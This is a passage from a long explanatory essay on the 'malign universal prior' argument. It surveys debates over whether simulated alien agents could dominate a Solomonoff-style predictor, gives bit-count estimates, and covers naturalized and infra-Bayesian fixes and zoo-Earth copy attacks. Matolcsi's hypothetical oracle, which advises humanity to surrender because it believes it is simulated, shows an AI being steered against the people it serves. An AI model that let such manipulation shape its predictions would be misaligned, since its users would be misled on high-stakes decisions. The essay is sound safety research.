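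This version doesn't need life to evolve or spread, because a program could describe the reasoner directly. Mikulik considers a string S that people care about predicting, and a second string S′ that begins the same way but then continues differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural source of S′ takes 10,000 bits to describe. A program containing a reasoner and some simple goals could easily be shorter. The reasoner could search through a vast number of simulated worlds, find people who are about to act on a prediction of S, and output S′ to mislead them. If the program takes 2,000 bits, it makes S′ about 2^8,000 times more probable than the natural source does.

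That is a large distortion of the prior, but it might not affect any prediction. If S has an intended hypothesis of 250 bits, S is still about 2^1,750 times more probable than S′. On Mikulik's premise, reasoners could account for nearly all the probability of a false continuation, but something like Christiano's argument is needed to show that the false continuation could be about as probable as the true one. Mikulik read that argument as a way of building such a program out of a simple universe. He found it plausible for some strings but doubted that it applied to most.

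Mikulik's version also makes it easier to see a possible objection, which is that a program containing a reasoner should always be longer than the intended hypothesis. To mislead people about S, the reasoner apparently has to know how S begins, so its program should need all the information in the intended hypothesis plus the code for a reasoner. The anthropic update answers this. The program can leave the choice of target to the reasoner, who picks at random from the strings worth influencing, and picking one string from that small group takes fewer bits than picking it from all possible strings. The objection succeeds if this saves fewer bits than the reasoner's code adds.

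### Premises open to attack

Agents might have no motive to interfere, since simulating other civilisations takes computing power that they could use for things they value. Xu replies that the computing power required is relatively fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. They might even get people in other universes to write programs that bring the agents into existence there. If one civilisation in a thousand tries, this adds only 10 bits to c. Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim, since one sufficiently simple universe of interested agents would be enough.

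Different agents will want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests that if agents in 100 equally influential universes wanted to sway the same decision, those in each universe could act with a probability of 1% and expect to get a hundredth of the resources at stake, though this requires them to cooperate without communicating.

Christiano acknowledged a further difficulty, which is that the agents may have no motive to influence the prediction. A predictor that only reasons about the universal prior doesn't run the agents' program, so their actions don't cause its prediction. They have a reason to act only if they care that their choice is correlated with what the predictor concludes about them. If few agents care about this correlation, the malign hypotheses lose weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

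The agents also need somebody to influence. Mikulik doubted that anyone would act on the true universal prior, in which case agents would have little reason to spend resources on it. Xu considers the possibility that civilisations everywhere recognise the danger and refuse to use the prior, leaving no reason to attack it. This wouldn't work if some of them failed to notice the danger or couldn't coordinate. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the agents live inside computer programs and so can't compute the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does. A reply under that post is that the agents only have to understand the predictor well enough to influence it. Algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the agents might manage this with much less computing power than the predictor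 uses.

Another doubtful premise is that agents could learn enough about their output channel to control it. What the program prints doesn't affect their world, so they can't find out by experiment which reading rule it uses. Even a correct guess might not give them control. Xu points out that a simple rule could sample a cell at every tick of the Game of Life's clock, and the agents might be unable to build a machine that changes a cell that quickly. They would then have to use a slower channel, which might take more bits to specify.

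Finally, the argument depends on a count of bits that nobody has carried out. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* says it is hard to compare the number of universes full of agents with the number of people using the prior when the argument is purely verbal, and asks for at least some numerical estimates. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expects the argument to fail when somebody tries to formalize it. Christiano guessed that the agents' initial weight exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, which would put c below 20 or 30 bits. Xu's guesses about the anthropic update imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits. On these figures the agents would usually win, but an error of a little over 20 bits in either guess could put the intended hypothesis ahead.

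## Do malign hypotheses outweigh the intended one?

Christiano's and Xu's guesses usually give the agents' hypotheses more weight than the intended one, though not by much. In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, went through Christiano's original post almost line by line and concluded that malign hypotheses do not make up the bulk of the universal prior. Christiano replied at length, and the argument eventually came down to how many bits it takes to specify a few things. If Cohen's estimates are right, agents of this kind are no reason to repair the prior.

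### Writing on a tape that nobody can read

Cohen started from the fact that agents inside a Turing machine can't see its output. In his version of the machine, their universe exists on work tapes that the output tape never affects, so they could study physics for billions of years without learning what the machine prints.

The instructions for writing output are also independent of the instructions that run the universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine runs the same universe and writes a 0. Agents who want the next bit to be a 1 therefore seem to have no action that makes this more likely. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. This gives 3^80 possibilities, and agents with no reason to prefer any of them would need about 127 bits of luck to guess the right one.

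Christiano agreed that the agents can't know how the output works, but he thought that swapping 0s and 1s made almost no difference. It halves the agents' chance of guessing correctly, but it also halves the weight of the intended hypothesis, which has to output its bits the right way round too, so the odds between them stay the same.

He also considered what happens when the agents guess wrong about the output channel. Suppose they know that the camera has recorded a string x, and they want the predictor to predict a 1 next. They send x followed by a 1 as high-energy photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. If the machine reads the frequencies the other way round, it flips every bit, starting with the first. The output then doesn't match the camera's data, so the program loses its weight long before the prediction they want to influence. A wrong guess therefore never produces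 the right data followed by the wrong message.

Cohen thought agents who reasoned carefully would leave their output alone. If they believe that somebody is running their program because it has matched real data so far, they should conclude that their universe is already printing the right output and that a false prediction would end the simulation. Christiano replied that he meant channels that, like the intended program's, only start printing later.

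Cohen also doubted that an output channel the agents could easily control would be useful to them. A program that still has a lot of weight after matching a long record is probably one of the simplest programs that print that record. If the bits came from a simple part of the agents' universe, he argued, a much simpler program could have printed them without simulating the agents. The output would more likely depend on complicated features of their society, which are hard to change and which their neighbours care about. When Cohen imagined trying to influence outside observers from this position, the best plan he could think of was to make his own world turn out as he wanted them to believe theirs would, for example by showing that virtue is rewarded and that nuclear waste is easy to store.

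This seems to confuse the location of the data with their content. A grid cell may be easy to locate and still hold a complicated string if the agents have put one there. A simpler program that left out the agents and read the same cell would output something else.

### A camera is an unlikely channel too

Even so, the agents' chance of guessing the right channel may be tiny. Cohen argued that intelligence and effort don't help without evidence, and that the agents could do no better than the true prior distribution over channels. Christiano accepted this, but said the important comparison is between their best channels and the camera.

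Christiano suggested holding the physics fixed and considering every output rule that could be added to it. Most of these rules print garbage. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a fraction 2^(−1000) of the rules read a particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who control those events have almost no chance of being right about any given rule, but they control 2^400 times as much weight as the camera receives. He challenged Cohen to find any plausible rule for reading the camera for which Christiano couldn't describe a simpler rule that the agents could control.

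The agents can also use many channels at once and ignore the rules that nobody could control. If they write the same data in a million equally likely places, a rule is about a million times more likely to read it, a gain of about 20 bits. Christiano thought the disadvantage of living late in a crowded universe was small by comparison.

Whatever advantage the agents get from a better channel, they still have to send our camera's data through it rather than someone else's. Cohen thought this requirement made the comparison with the camera misleading, and it led him to a rival hypothesis without agents.

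### Acting only some of the time

The answer depends first on how many civilisations would try to influence the prior. Christiano thought one way for a civilisation to reduce the resources this takes was to decide at random whether to try. If it tries with a probability of 1%, and otherwise gets on with its own affairs, its hypothesis becomes only about 7 bits longer.

To Cohen, this looked like replacing rational choice with random choice, which reduces the benefit along with the cost. If a pair of shoes costs $100, more than he is willing to pay, he could buy them with a probability of 1% and spend only $1 on average, but he would also get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

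Christiano replied that the agents' influence is not proportional to their weight. Suppose they outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, so they have 99.9% of the total weight. If they act only half the time, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and they still have 99.8%. If they act 1% of the time, the odds fall to 10 to 1 and they still have about 91%, while using a hundredth of the resources in expectation.

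Randomising to save effort works only if the agents already have a large lead over the intended hypothesis. If the two start level, halving the agents' effort cuts their share of the probability from 50% to 33%. Christiano also noted that randomising could fail if other agents were competing to influence the same prediction. It is therefore a good answer to the objection that agents with a large advantage wouldn't bother to use it, but it doesn't show that they have such an advantage.

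### The anthropic update without the agents

Cohen's main argument was that a program could make the anthropic update directly. Christiano had described the update in a few sentences, so it can't be very complicated. A program could sample strings from the universal prior, keep only those that somebody uses for an important decision, and print one of them. This program would match our camera's data as well as the agents do, and it would never switch to deceptive predictions, because it contains no agents that have chosen to deceive.

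The symbols from the last section show why this matters. The intended hypothesis takes K bits and the anthropic update saves s of them. The agents take c bits to specify and then K − s bits to pick our string. If the direct program takes d bits, the totals are

agents: c + (K − s)

direct program: d + (K − s)

intended hypothesis: K

Picking out our string takes the same number of bits for the agents as for the direct program. The agents' description therefore has to be shorter than s to beat the intended hypothesis, and shorter than d to beat the direct program. If d is smaller than s, the direct program beats the intended hypothesis, and people get unmanipulated predictions from a program nobody intended.

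Christiano had anticipated a rival like this and thought it would be too long, because defining the universal prior in code takes more bits than defining a simple universe with life in it. Cohen answered that the agents' hypothesis has a similar length penalty. Advanced life needs a universe that can support computers, so simple worlds in which the right computation arises by itself might be at least as common as simple worlds in which life does. A program might also avoid spelling out the prior by referring to whichever prior the people in a simulated world use. It would still need code to recognise people, predictions and importance, which nobody has written.

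### Cohen's estimates in bits

Cohen then gave a numerical range for each step. Each range is a 50% interval for what his best guess would become if he spent an hour thinking about it alone and had to write up his reasoning. The ranges measure how settled his opinion was, so the true values could easily lie outside them.

| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
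| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| Agents guess well about an output they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| Agents decide to send the anthropically updated distribution | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| Agents decide to deceive at the decisive moment | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for malign agents | 96 bits | |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The direct program is 66 bits shorter, which makes it about 7 × 10^19 times as probable. After Christiano questioned what the third row was meant to include, Cohen lowered it from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. That cut the agents' total to 81 bits and the direct program's lead to 51 bits, which reduced the odds by a factor of more than 30,000, to about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

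Adding up the revised ranges gives an idea of how much further the result could move.

| | Agents | Direct program | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's revised best guesses | 81 | 30 | Direct program, 51 bits |
| Everything at the low end | 44 | 18 | Direct program, 26 bits |
| Everything at the high end | 187 | 100 | Direct program, 87 bits |
| Agents low, direct program high | 44 | 100 | Agents, 56 bits |
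| Agents high, direct program low | 187 | 18 | Direct program, 169 bits |

Cohen described the ranges as fairly correlated. If all the rows tend to be too high or too low together, the direct program stays ahead throughout. The agents win only if his estimates for them and for the direct program were wrong in opposite directions. This is plausible, because Christiano more or less argues that Cohen made both mistakes.

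Cohen's figures also give the agents less weight than the intended hypothesis. Xu's guesses imply that the anthropic update saves 30 to 40 bits, and Cohen's first two rows alone total 36 bits.

The two rows about what agents decide to do add up to 20 bits, which means only about one civilisation in a million would both try to influence the prior and use its influence to deceive. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low, though "not totally indefensible". But on Cohen's numbers, even if every civilisation did both, the agents' total would still be 61 bits, 31 more than the direct program's.

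The 5 bits for deception come from Cohen's view that most civilisations trying to control their output would do so to survive. They would believe that a wrong prediction ends their simulation, so 31 out of 32 would keep predicting accurately. Christiano thought this belief rested on bad metaphysics, and saw no reason to separate wanting to influence a predictor from being willing to mislead it. But if Cohen is right about these civilisations, agents might control a predictor almost entirely and it would still give the real report from the sealed room a probability of around 97%.

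### Searching for signals

Christiano replied to the table that Cohen had given the direct program an advantage the agents could have too. The direct program searches many possible worlds until it finds an important prediction, while Cohen's agents have to emerge in one particular world and guess how some fixed rule will read it. A fairer rival would also search many worlds, looking for some pattern that agents could have made in order to be found.

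Such a pattern could be almost anything easy to describe. A program might look for the string that appears most often, the record of the highest-energy experiments, or whatever is strangest by some simple measure. Civilisations trying to influence the prior would work out which searches were the shortest and produce whatever those searches look for. Christiano thought it extremely likely that such a search takes fewer bits than a search for important predictions, because the civilisations can adapt to the search, whereas the people who use predictors aren't trying to be found.

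He added that the search could avoid much of the penalty for assuming that the agents decide to get involved. If hardly anything except a deliberate signal produces the pattern, finding the pattern already selects the civilisations that chose to send a signal.

Cohen agreed that searching would save the agents a significant number of bits, but he thought the program would need more code after it had found a signal. Different civilisations would send different signals, and one civilisation might send many, so the program would have to combine or choose between them. It would then have to turn a physical object into a string of bits. He also pointed out that a broader search isn't always simpler. A program that looks for prime numbers is probably shorter than one that looks for numbers with fewer than six factors, even though every prime has fewer than six factors. His very preliminary guess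 was that the two searches came within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

That is close enough for the remaining assumptions to decide the result. Suppose the search for important predictions takes 30 bits, as in the table. If the search for signals also takes 30, and the agents need the full 20 bits for their decisions, their total is 50 bits and they lose by a factor of a million. If their search is 15 bits shorter, their total is 35 and they lose by a factor of 32. If the search for signals also removes the need for the 15 bits for deciding to send anything, their total is 20 and they win by a factor of about a thousand. The exchange gives no good reason to choose one of these cases over the others, so Cohen's original lead of 66 bits looks much less secure.

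### Predictoria and Adversaria

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* reaches a similar comparison by a different argument. Wyeth describes two universes: Predictoria, where people use the universal prior, and Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence them. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate Predictoria faithfully up to a pivotal moment and then interfere. For people in Predictoria, the malign hypothesis is, in effect, that they are in one of these simulations.

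Wyeth had previously argued that this hypothesis only adds complexity to ordinary physics. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied with an accounting that Wyeth quotes in full. Suppose both universes are deterministic and have the same laws but different starting conditions. The two programs then need

for the real Predictoria: laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + a pointer to the planet

for a simulated one: laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + a pointer to the simulation

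The laws add the same length to both programs, so they cancel out of the comparison. The starting conditions and the pointers may also be about equally long. All of Adversaria's technology comes from running the laws forward, so the program doesn't have to describe it. Wei Dai concluded that each simulation carries roughly the same weight as the real planet. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together they have nearly all the weight.

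Running a trillion simulations may not help Adversaria, because the probabilities of all the pointers into a given universe can't add up to more than one. If a program has to specify one of a trillion simulations, that takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion. Adversaria gains only if its simulations take up a larger share of the pointers than real predictors do in their own universe. In a comment under the post, Wyeth likewise denies that running a trillion simulations makes a civilisation a trillion times more probable than running one.

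Wei Dai also suggested that the simulators could keep up their weight by shutting down each simulation after interfering with it and starting another from the real Predictoria's untouched history. This may slow the loss of weight, but it can't reverse the loss if the intended hypothesis is deterministic. Each later simulation has had its own program in the prior from the beginning, so starting it adds no weight. The intended hypothesis keeps its full weight as long as it is right, and every simulation that has departed from the facts is eliminated.

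Wyeth drops the assumption that both universes have the same laws and reduces the problem to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to the particular predictor in Predictoria. The intended hypothesis has to include that whole pointer, while the anthropic update supplies most of it for Adversaria.

According to Wyeth, this can't give Adversaria a very large advantage. Intelligent life comes to fill Adversaria, so its physics is a fairly short way of specifying what intelligence is. An honest program could use that physics as a definition to find the intelligent predictors in Predictoria. It would be longer than the malign program only by the code needed to recognise the same sort of thing in another universe. This is close to Cohen's direct program, and here too nobody knows how long the recognition code would be.

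The post then lists what the attack requires of Adversaria, including some conditions that Christiano's premises don't mention. Intelligence has to evolve there rather than be written into the program, because a program that already contained a definition of intelligence could point to the predictor in Predictoria instead. It probably has to evolve fairly quickly, too. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of rational agents, noticed that a pointer to a very late time might take too many bits. The program could wait until intelligent life appears, but then it would need to contain a definition of intelligence. It could also wait for a round number of steps, but the agents would need to have their simulations running by then.

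Adversaria also needs a great deal of computing power and inhabitants who care strongly about influencing other mathematically possible universes. Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. The inhabitants may also have to coordinate with those of every other universe who have the same idea. This is hard because none of them can compute the universal prior, so they may struggle to reason about one another. Coordination isn't always necessary, though, because their values might happen to push predictions the same way.

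The argument also depends on Predictoria, which must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's people, or their predictor, must also be able to work out what Adversaria would do, though they could presumably do so only approximately.

Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Even if Adversaria meets every requirement, it doesn't start with much more weight than the intended hypothesis, and it loses weight as time passes without interference.

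### Why would anyone do it?

All of these counts assume that some agents want to act. Christiano said this assumption would be the main point of disagreement for many people, and it was his own main uncertainty about the broader question.

Agents can't causally affect the predictions of a predictor that only reasons about them. If they follow *causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only what its actions cause, they have no reason to try to influence those predictions. If only one civilisation in a thousand cares about a correlation between its actions and the predictor's conclusions, the malign hypothesis gets about 10 bits longer.

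Christiano offered a version that he considered more robust. Suppose the predictor simulates the early history of various civilisations to see whether they commit themselves to influencing the prior. A civilisation that might be one of those simulations then has an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment, since doing so will affect what the predictor concludes. This version needs a predictor that examines civilisations in enough detail to detect their commitments, so a civilisation's motive depends partly on how the predictor's builders designed it.

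Some commenters on Wyeth's post look for a solution in the predictor's decision theory. One suggests that a user who firmly refuses to do what the simulators want gives them no reason to simulate anyone. The reply is that malign hypotheses look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about how the world works, not like an attack, and an agent can't choose its actions without relying on its beliefs. Refusal might work against an open threat, but a user who received a plausible prediction wouldn't know there was anything to refuse.

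The agents might also decide that manipulation is not worth the effort. In an earlier discussion, a critic argued that so many civilisations would compete that each could expect very little influence on anyone's beliefs. Christiano replied that the critic was conceding the point. If few civilisations interfere, each of them gets a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join. They should stop joining only when the returns no longer justify the effort, and by then manipulators hold most of the weight. But this reasoning assumes that malign programs can outweigh honest ones once enough civilisations try. If the direct program is 50 bits shorter, the returns are too small from the start for any civilisation to join.

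The agents have to reproduce the camera's data exactly, and Christiano did concede that some real data might be predictable only by simulating history in complete detail. If that takes too much computation for them, the universal prior could be benign once it has been given real data. He didn't think this would protect a system that only tries to reason about the prior, because such a system couldn't tell an exact reconstruction of history from a good approximation any better than the simulators could.

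### What it would take to settle the comparison

Finding three lengths on an agreed reference machine could in principle settle Christiano and Cohen's disagreement: c for the malign agents, d for the direct program, and s for the saving from the anthropic update. The prior is malign in Christiano's sense only if c is smaller than both d and s, or if there are enough separate malign programs to make up the difference.

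An upper limit on the length of the shortest program for a task is easy to establish in theory, by writing a program that does the task and counting its bits. A lower limit requires showing that no shorter program does the same task, and no general method can do that, for the same reason that nobody can compute the universal prior. To show that programs containing malign agents outweigh direct ones, or the reverse, somebody would have to write a short program of one kind and then rule out every shorter program of the other. There are about a billion programs of 30 bits, and any of them might produce a civilisation after running for longer than anyone could wait.

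Nobody can currently establish even the upper limits. Christiano guesses that two to four states are enough for a universe with life, but checking this would mean running a tiny machine until something evolved. The intended hypothesis needs a description of our own physics, and nobody knows how long that description is. Nor has anyone turned "an important decision made with this prior" into code, so d could be 30 bits or several thousand.

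The answer may also depend on the choice of universal machine, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls a big open question. A change of machine that moved 10 bits from one side to the other would reverse the result in the closer of the cases above. And c includes the probability that a civilisation billions of years older than ours decides to use its resources to mislead strangers, which depends on what such beings would want and so can't be settled by a better estimate of program lengths.

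## Making the predictor aware that it is a physical machine

Malign hypotheses have an advantage over the intended one because of the anthropic update, which saves them s bits because the agents consider only strings that inform important decisions. Nobody knows how large s is, but the advantage would disappear if the predictor made the same update. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor suggests that a "naturalized" variant of Solomonoff induction might do this, and describes how aliens could defeat it.

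### Hypotheses that leave the predictor out

A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction doesn't have to include a machine that reads its output and predicts the next bit. Wyeth notes that the prior allows the observations to come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust. But people who build a predictor of our universe know that the predictor is itself part of that universe.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel blame what they call the cartesian framework, in which an agent and its environment are separate and only exchange observations and actions. Besides the laws of physics, each cartesian hypothesis needs a *bridge rule*, their name for an output channel. They think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

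In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives an example of the trouble this causes. Somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. This is absurd as physics, because a law that depended on one camera would have to describe the camera. But for a cartesian agent, the hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all the pixels are black" is a very short description of the agent's own data.

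A *naturalized inductor* assumes it is a physical object. In each possible universe, it looks for machines that run its program and have received the data so far, and works out what those machines receive next. It needs no bits to rule out dust clouds, because dust clouds don't run its program.

In the invented example from earlier, the 240-bit agents outweigh the 250-bit intended hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. If the predictor makes the update too, the intended hypothesis needs only 200 bits and outweighs the same agents by about a trillion to one. Whatever the size of s, its advantage is a factor of 2^c, where c is the number of bits that specify the agents themselves (40 in this example).

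### Letting hypotheses look for the predictor's program

A comment under Taylor's post proposes letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's source code using few bits, much as a programmer calls a library function without typing it out. A hypothesis could then be, in effect, "find the place in spacetime where this program is running, and print what it receives". Normally that hypothesis would have to contain the whole program, and if the program were a million bits long, describing where the camera is would take far fewer bits. The predictor's designers might also supply models of physics, or even its bridge rules, in the same way.

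Malign hypotheses can also use the discount, for instance to find predictors that the agents inside them have built. The commenter hopes only to bring the correct hypothesis "in the same ballpark" as the malicious ones, and considers it a separate problem to decide how to act while both have substantial weight.

The predictor also needs source code to refer to. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can't define itself this way because it is uncomputable and its source code would be infinitely long. The same applies to Solomonoff induction, so only a computable predictor that approximates it could use this repair.

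### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel formalize the idea of a program that looks for itself. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the universe without giving any observer a special place. It also includes beliefs about what various computer programs output and how those outputs are connected with physical events. The agent knows its own source code and must work out from the hypothesis where, if anywhere, that code is running.

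Their test for whether the universe is running a program is whether the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input, and supposes first that the output is to raise its left hand, then that it is to raise its right. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in the two cases, the universe is running the agent on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the world is the same either way, the agent has no reason to think it will ever see one.

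The test can also give an intermediate answer. Suppose a lamp has a 90% chance of being on if a program outputs 0, and a 20% chance if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 30% (20% for "on" and 10% for "off"), so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 30%.

To compare the two cases, the agent has to assume nothing about the program's output. Infra-Bayesian theory allows this by representing beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each course of action by the worst distribution in the set.

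Kosoy and Appel illustrate the effect on hostile hypotheses by imagining a cartesian AI called Kappa and a superintelligent agent called Mu in a hypothetical universe. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and stores the result somewhere easy to describe, which gives the simulation a shorter bridge rule than Kappa's real camera. In the interview, Kosoy suggests that the saving might be a hundred bits, which would make the simulation 2^100 times as likely and leave Kappa practically certain of being inside it. A physicalist agent doesn't need a bridge rule, so Mu gains nothing by offering a shorter one. Kosoy and Appel conclude that such attacks are still possible, but the malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

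The theory is unfinished. Kosoy told Filan that the article proves no bounds on how much an agent loses while learning, and Kosoy and Appel list a physicalist counterpart of the Solomonoff prior as still to be defined. The theory also has an odd consequence, which they call the monotonicity principle: a physicalist agent can't usefully prefer that a program not run, even if the program amounts to a person in agony. The agent judges everything by the worst case, and it can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a finer description of the universe might reveal it running at a smaller scale. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors called the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to the theory and reported little progress on the open problems, but still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

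### A million built copies

If somebody solved all these problems and built a naturalized inductor, Taylor imagines that alien civilisations might spend part of their resources attacking it. The aliens guess what data the humans' predictor has received and build naturalized inductors of their own. They feed these machines the same data, followed by a continuation they have chosen, such as a manipulative message.

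The humans' predictor estimates which physical copy of itself it is. If there is one natural copy and the aliens have built a million others with the same data, counting copies gives the natural one a probability of about one in a million. The predictor therefore assigns near certainty to the aliens' message and prints it as the report from the sealed room.

The aliens in this attack can live in our own universe rather than a simple universe with different physics, so the c bits that put other agents at a trillion-to-one disadvantage don't protect the predictor from them. The number of copies also matters more than it did for Solomonoff induction, where the bits needed to specify one copy cancelled the benefit of having many. A naturalized inductor that counts copies gives each one equal weight, so whoever builds the most copies has the most influence.

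Aliens could match years of sensor data exactly by making planets that start out like natural ones and letting history run. Any one of these planets would be extremely unlikely to produce our exact record, but so is any one natural planet. If the two chances are equal, they cancel, and the odds across all the ways the universe might have turned out are still a million to one in the aliens' favor. If the aliens' planets are poor imitations that produce our record only a thousandth as often, the odds fall to a thousand to one, which is still enough for the aliens to control the prediction.

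### Real planets instead of simulations

Counting only real predictors wouldn't stop the aliens, even if there is some way to tell that a simulated human isn't real, as Taylor allows there may be. With so many galaxies available, the aliens could use some of them for *zoo Earths*, physical planets that resemble the ones on which life evolves naturally. On a zoo Earth, real people build a real predictor and put a real person in a sealed room. When the report matters, tiny machines that the aliens have hidden on the planet influence what the person says.

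Wei Dai's accounting, which Wyeth quotes, makes a similar assumption, but with full-scale physical reconstructions and hidden nanobots instead of ordinary simulations. Wei Dai adds that civilisations at our stage must be fairly likely to build such reconstructions, or "zoos", later on, although a large number of copies can make up for a low probability. If only one civilisation in 10,000 built zoos, but each one that did made a million planets, there would still be about 100 zoo Earths for every natural one.

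A naturalized inductor could refuse to count copies, as a physicalist agent does. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, but the count is much less clear for one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the universe either runs the agent's program on a given history or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, so a million identical predictors count for no more than one.

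That removes the million-to-one ratio without replacing it. The natural predictor and the built ones share a history until the report arrives, when the natural one receives the real report and the built ones the planted one. A physicalist hypothesis can predict both events. But the people outside the sealed room wanted to know how likely each report was, and the theory gives no ratio between the two.

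It does specify how an agent with goals should choose, but this may give the aliens another way to influence the agent. For an agent that cares only about its own observations, Kosoy and Appel score an outcome by how well the agent's best-off copy does. Aliens could apparently exploit this by building a single copy and rewarding it very highly for doing what they want.

### Is the predictor making a mistake?

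If there really are a million zoo Earths with our data, the predictors on those Earths are correct to expect the planted report, because it does arrive there. Only the predictor on the natural Earth is wrong, so this is an excellent predictor by the usual standards of accuracy. One commenter under Taylor's post defends its reasoning, arguing that someone who thinks aliens have probably made copies of them, and that these copies will see something quite different in the next hour, should take seriously the possibility that they are a copy.

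Wyeth used to defend Solomonoff induction itself in a similar way. On that view, the universal prior is a proper way to reason about evidence. If using it leads to the conclusion that the predictor may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should worry about that too, so it isn't really an attack.

Wyeth partly gave this up in 2025, after conversations with several other researchers at a conference. The reason was that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer. It ought to be obvious that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor, but Solomonoff induction treats this as a remarkable coincidence and can then favour an elaborate explanation for it. Wyeth compares this to a person who finds it so unlikely to be a conscious being instead of a rock that they conclude the universe must have a conscious creator who takes a personal interest in them.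 Wyeth thinks this mistake gives the malign prior argument some support.

This reason for calling the belief a mistake doesn't apply to a naturalized inductor, which already expects to be a predictor. If it concludes that it is on a zoo Earth, that is because it thinks aliens build zoo Earths. It could be wrong about the aliens, but that would be an ordinary factual error that people with the same information would also make. So Wyeth's old defence seems to work for the predictor meant to fix Solomonoff induction, though it no longer works for Solomonoff induction itself.

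### An oracle that gives in to the aliens

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. In its scenario, humanity has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, people ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

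By normal calculations, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the oracle notices that a simulation containing only an oracle and its observations would need very little computation. A civilisation that wanted to influence decisions like this one could run millions of them, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It estimates that such civilisations usually have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would simulate a President who disapproves if the oracle recommends war and approves if it recommends giving in. The oracle therefore answers that giving in is more likely to please the President.

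Matolcsi has two objections to this. The first is that the oracle and the people have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. A poor farmer whose land goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to sway an oracle. This is a good argument given what the farmer knows, but the oracle believes the farmer doesn't exist outside the one sentence it has heard.

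Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. Even if the oracle took everyone's existence for granted, somebody who could influence the future of a whole universe by simulating all of Earth would still need relatively little compute to do it. The oracle and the farmer might then agree that they were probably both in a simulation, and the recommendation would be just as bad for real humanity.

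The universal prior enters the story only when the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many simulated oracles and infinitely many real ones, and one can't compare them by counting. The universal prior supplies weights by giving more to universes with short descriptions, and to moments that are easy to describe within them. Simulators who can't win by running many simulations can instead run one in a simple universe, at an easily described place. Otherwise Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are the same. Matolcsi finds the weighting of moments very strange, and quotes a friend who believes in it and who said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it "was surely a great benefit to our souls". (A commenter pointed out that the hottest known objects are still astronomical ones.)

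If Matolcsi is right, the bit count in the last section matters less than it seemed to, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, whether or not a tiny Turing machine can produce a civilisation. But this version of the argument needs many such simulators to exist, and it needs the oracle to have some information about what they want.

Several commenters doubt the second of these. One argues that every set of values is as likely as its opposite, so an oracle learns nothing about the simulators from being in a simulation. The simulators might even be future humans trying to undo the aliens' influence. Matolcsi replies that all possible simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. The commenters have a point about the treaty in the story, where a slight error about the average simulator could reverse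 the advice. Matolcsi's reply is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on knowing any particular simulator's values. Matolcsi also concedes that the whole argument is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

### Changing the beliefs or changing the decision

The disagreement between the oracle and the farmer is a problem with beliefs, and naturalized induction is the right kind of fix. Kosoy gave Filan a similar account of the malign prior, in which an AI and its user see the same evidence from different positions and reach different conclusions. Kosoy conjectures, though nobody has proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree because none of them treats its own point of view as special.

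If everyone agrees that they are probably in a zoo, their agreement doesn't help the people outside the sealed room. More evidence won't help either, because the aliens have made sure the evidence is the same on both kinds of planet until the report arrives. The stakes are higher on the natural Earth, where people may be deciding the future of a large part of the universe, than in a zoo, where people control only what the aliens have given them.

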